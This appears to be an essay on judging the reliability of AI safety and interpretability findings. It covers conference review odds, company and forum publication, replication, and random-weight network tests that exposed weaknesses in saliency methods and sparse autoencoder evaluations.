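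Acceptance can even lower the odds that a result is sound. If flawed papers tend to report more surprising results and reviewers like surprises, a conference could accept flawed papers at a higher rate than sound ones. Nobody has measured how often this happens in safety or interpretability research.

A reviewing mandate changes these numbers only if it changes the first column. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same 1% chance of noticing the flaw as the other three raises the multiplier from 1.03 to 1.04. Replacing one specialist who would notice it half the time with an author from another field who never would lowers the multiplier from 8 to 4.

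### Results that never go through a conference

Many safety and interpretability results reach the public without any conference review. AI companies put studies on their own websites, often with the release of a new model, and independent researchers post theirs on forums. Preprint servers carry both kinds of work, usually months before a conference decides whether to accept it.

People who write company reports have a great advantage because they can use the model. Their colleagues may also have checked the work more thoroughly than a conference reviewer would. But outsiders can't see those checks, and the company has a commercial interest in how its models look. Findings that embarrass the company therefore deserve more weight than findings that flatter it, though embarrassing findings can be wrong too.

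Forum posts get comments instead of reviews. The best comments come from people who know the subject well and chose to read the post because it interested them, which isn't true of some reviewers with five compulsory papers. The workshop's chairs published their detector analysis as a forum post. One commenter added that single-author submissions to the journal TMLR had risen thirteenfold in a year, and others discussed remedies. However, a post with no critical comments may have had no careful readers, whereas a conference requires somebody to look at each paper.

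ICLR lets the public discuss submissions and, after the decision, publishes the authors' names on all of them, including the rejected ones. The workshop's chairs recommend that other venues do the same, so that people who repeatedly submit careless work get a reputation for it. TMLR asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims, and less about how important the claims are. Acceptance there is therefore closer to a judgment of correctness than acceptance at a large conference, although TMLR's reviewers face the same limits on what they can rerun.

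Released code and data let others repeat the analysis. That catches bugs and figures that don't match the experiment, but a rerun repeats any flaws in the test's design. Replication goes further, because a second team builds its own version of the experiment, ideally on another model. Suppose that a sound result would replicate 80% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. A successful replication then multiplies the odds that the result is sound by eight, as much as approval from three reviewers who each catch half of all serious flaws. A reader who was 50% confident in the result would become 89% confident after a successful replication and 18% confident after a failed one.

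The work needed to check a result differs greatly between subjects. Another group can replicate a study of a small open model in a few days, but only the developer can repeat a study of an unreleased model, unless it gives outsiders access. Checking is easier in mathematics. When an OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of Paul Erdős, mathematicians could verify it without knowing anything about the model. Nobody has an equally decisive check for the claim that a certain group of neurons represents honesty.

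### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it hadn't corrected for testing thousands of spots at once. If 50,000 independent spots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear active by chance.

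In interpretability, a network with random weights serves the same purpose as the salmon. It has had no training, so any method that appears to find learned concepts in it must be finding something else. Researchers have used this test to correct two influential kinds of claim.

Feature attribution methods highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output. For a photograph labelled "bird", a method might light up the bird's outline. Conferences had accepted papers on several such methods, and the pictures were persuasive. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still gave nearly the same pictures, so those pictures couldn't have shown what the networks had learned. These methods were behaving much like software that traces the edges of objects. Other methods, including some simpler ones,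 passed the test.

One of the methods that failed, guided backpropagation, dates from 2014, so people had been using it for about four years. Reviewers had looked at the highlighted birds and dogs, and the highlights were where a person would expect them. Another research team found the problem by running an experiment that the original papers lacked.

The second correction came faster. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break another network's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or language models then try to describe each feature in words, such as "mentions of legal contracts". Researchers often took it as a good sign when many features were easy to describe. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well as those from trained models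 on automated tests of how easily they can be described.

The experiment shows that a method hasn't necessarily discovered a model's concepts just because its features are easy to describe. It doesn't show that the features found in trained models are meaningless. Some of the structure may come from the text itself, since words that occur together leave patterns in the activity of even a random network. This objection applies less to papers that test their features in another way, for instance by changing a feature and predicting how the model's output will change.

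In both cases, other researchers made the correction after the methods were in wide use, and the original papers remain in the published record. A reader who looks one up today will see that a conference accepted it, but will have to search the later literature to learn that its main evidence was weaker than it seemed. For a new interpretability paper, the quickest check is whether the authors ran their method on an untrained network and reported the results.
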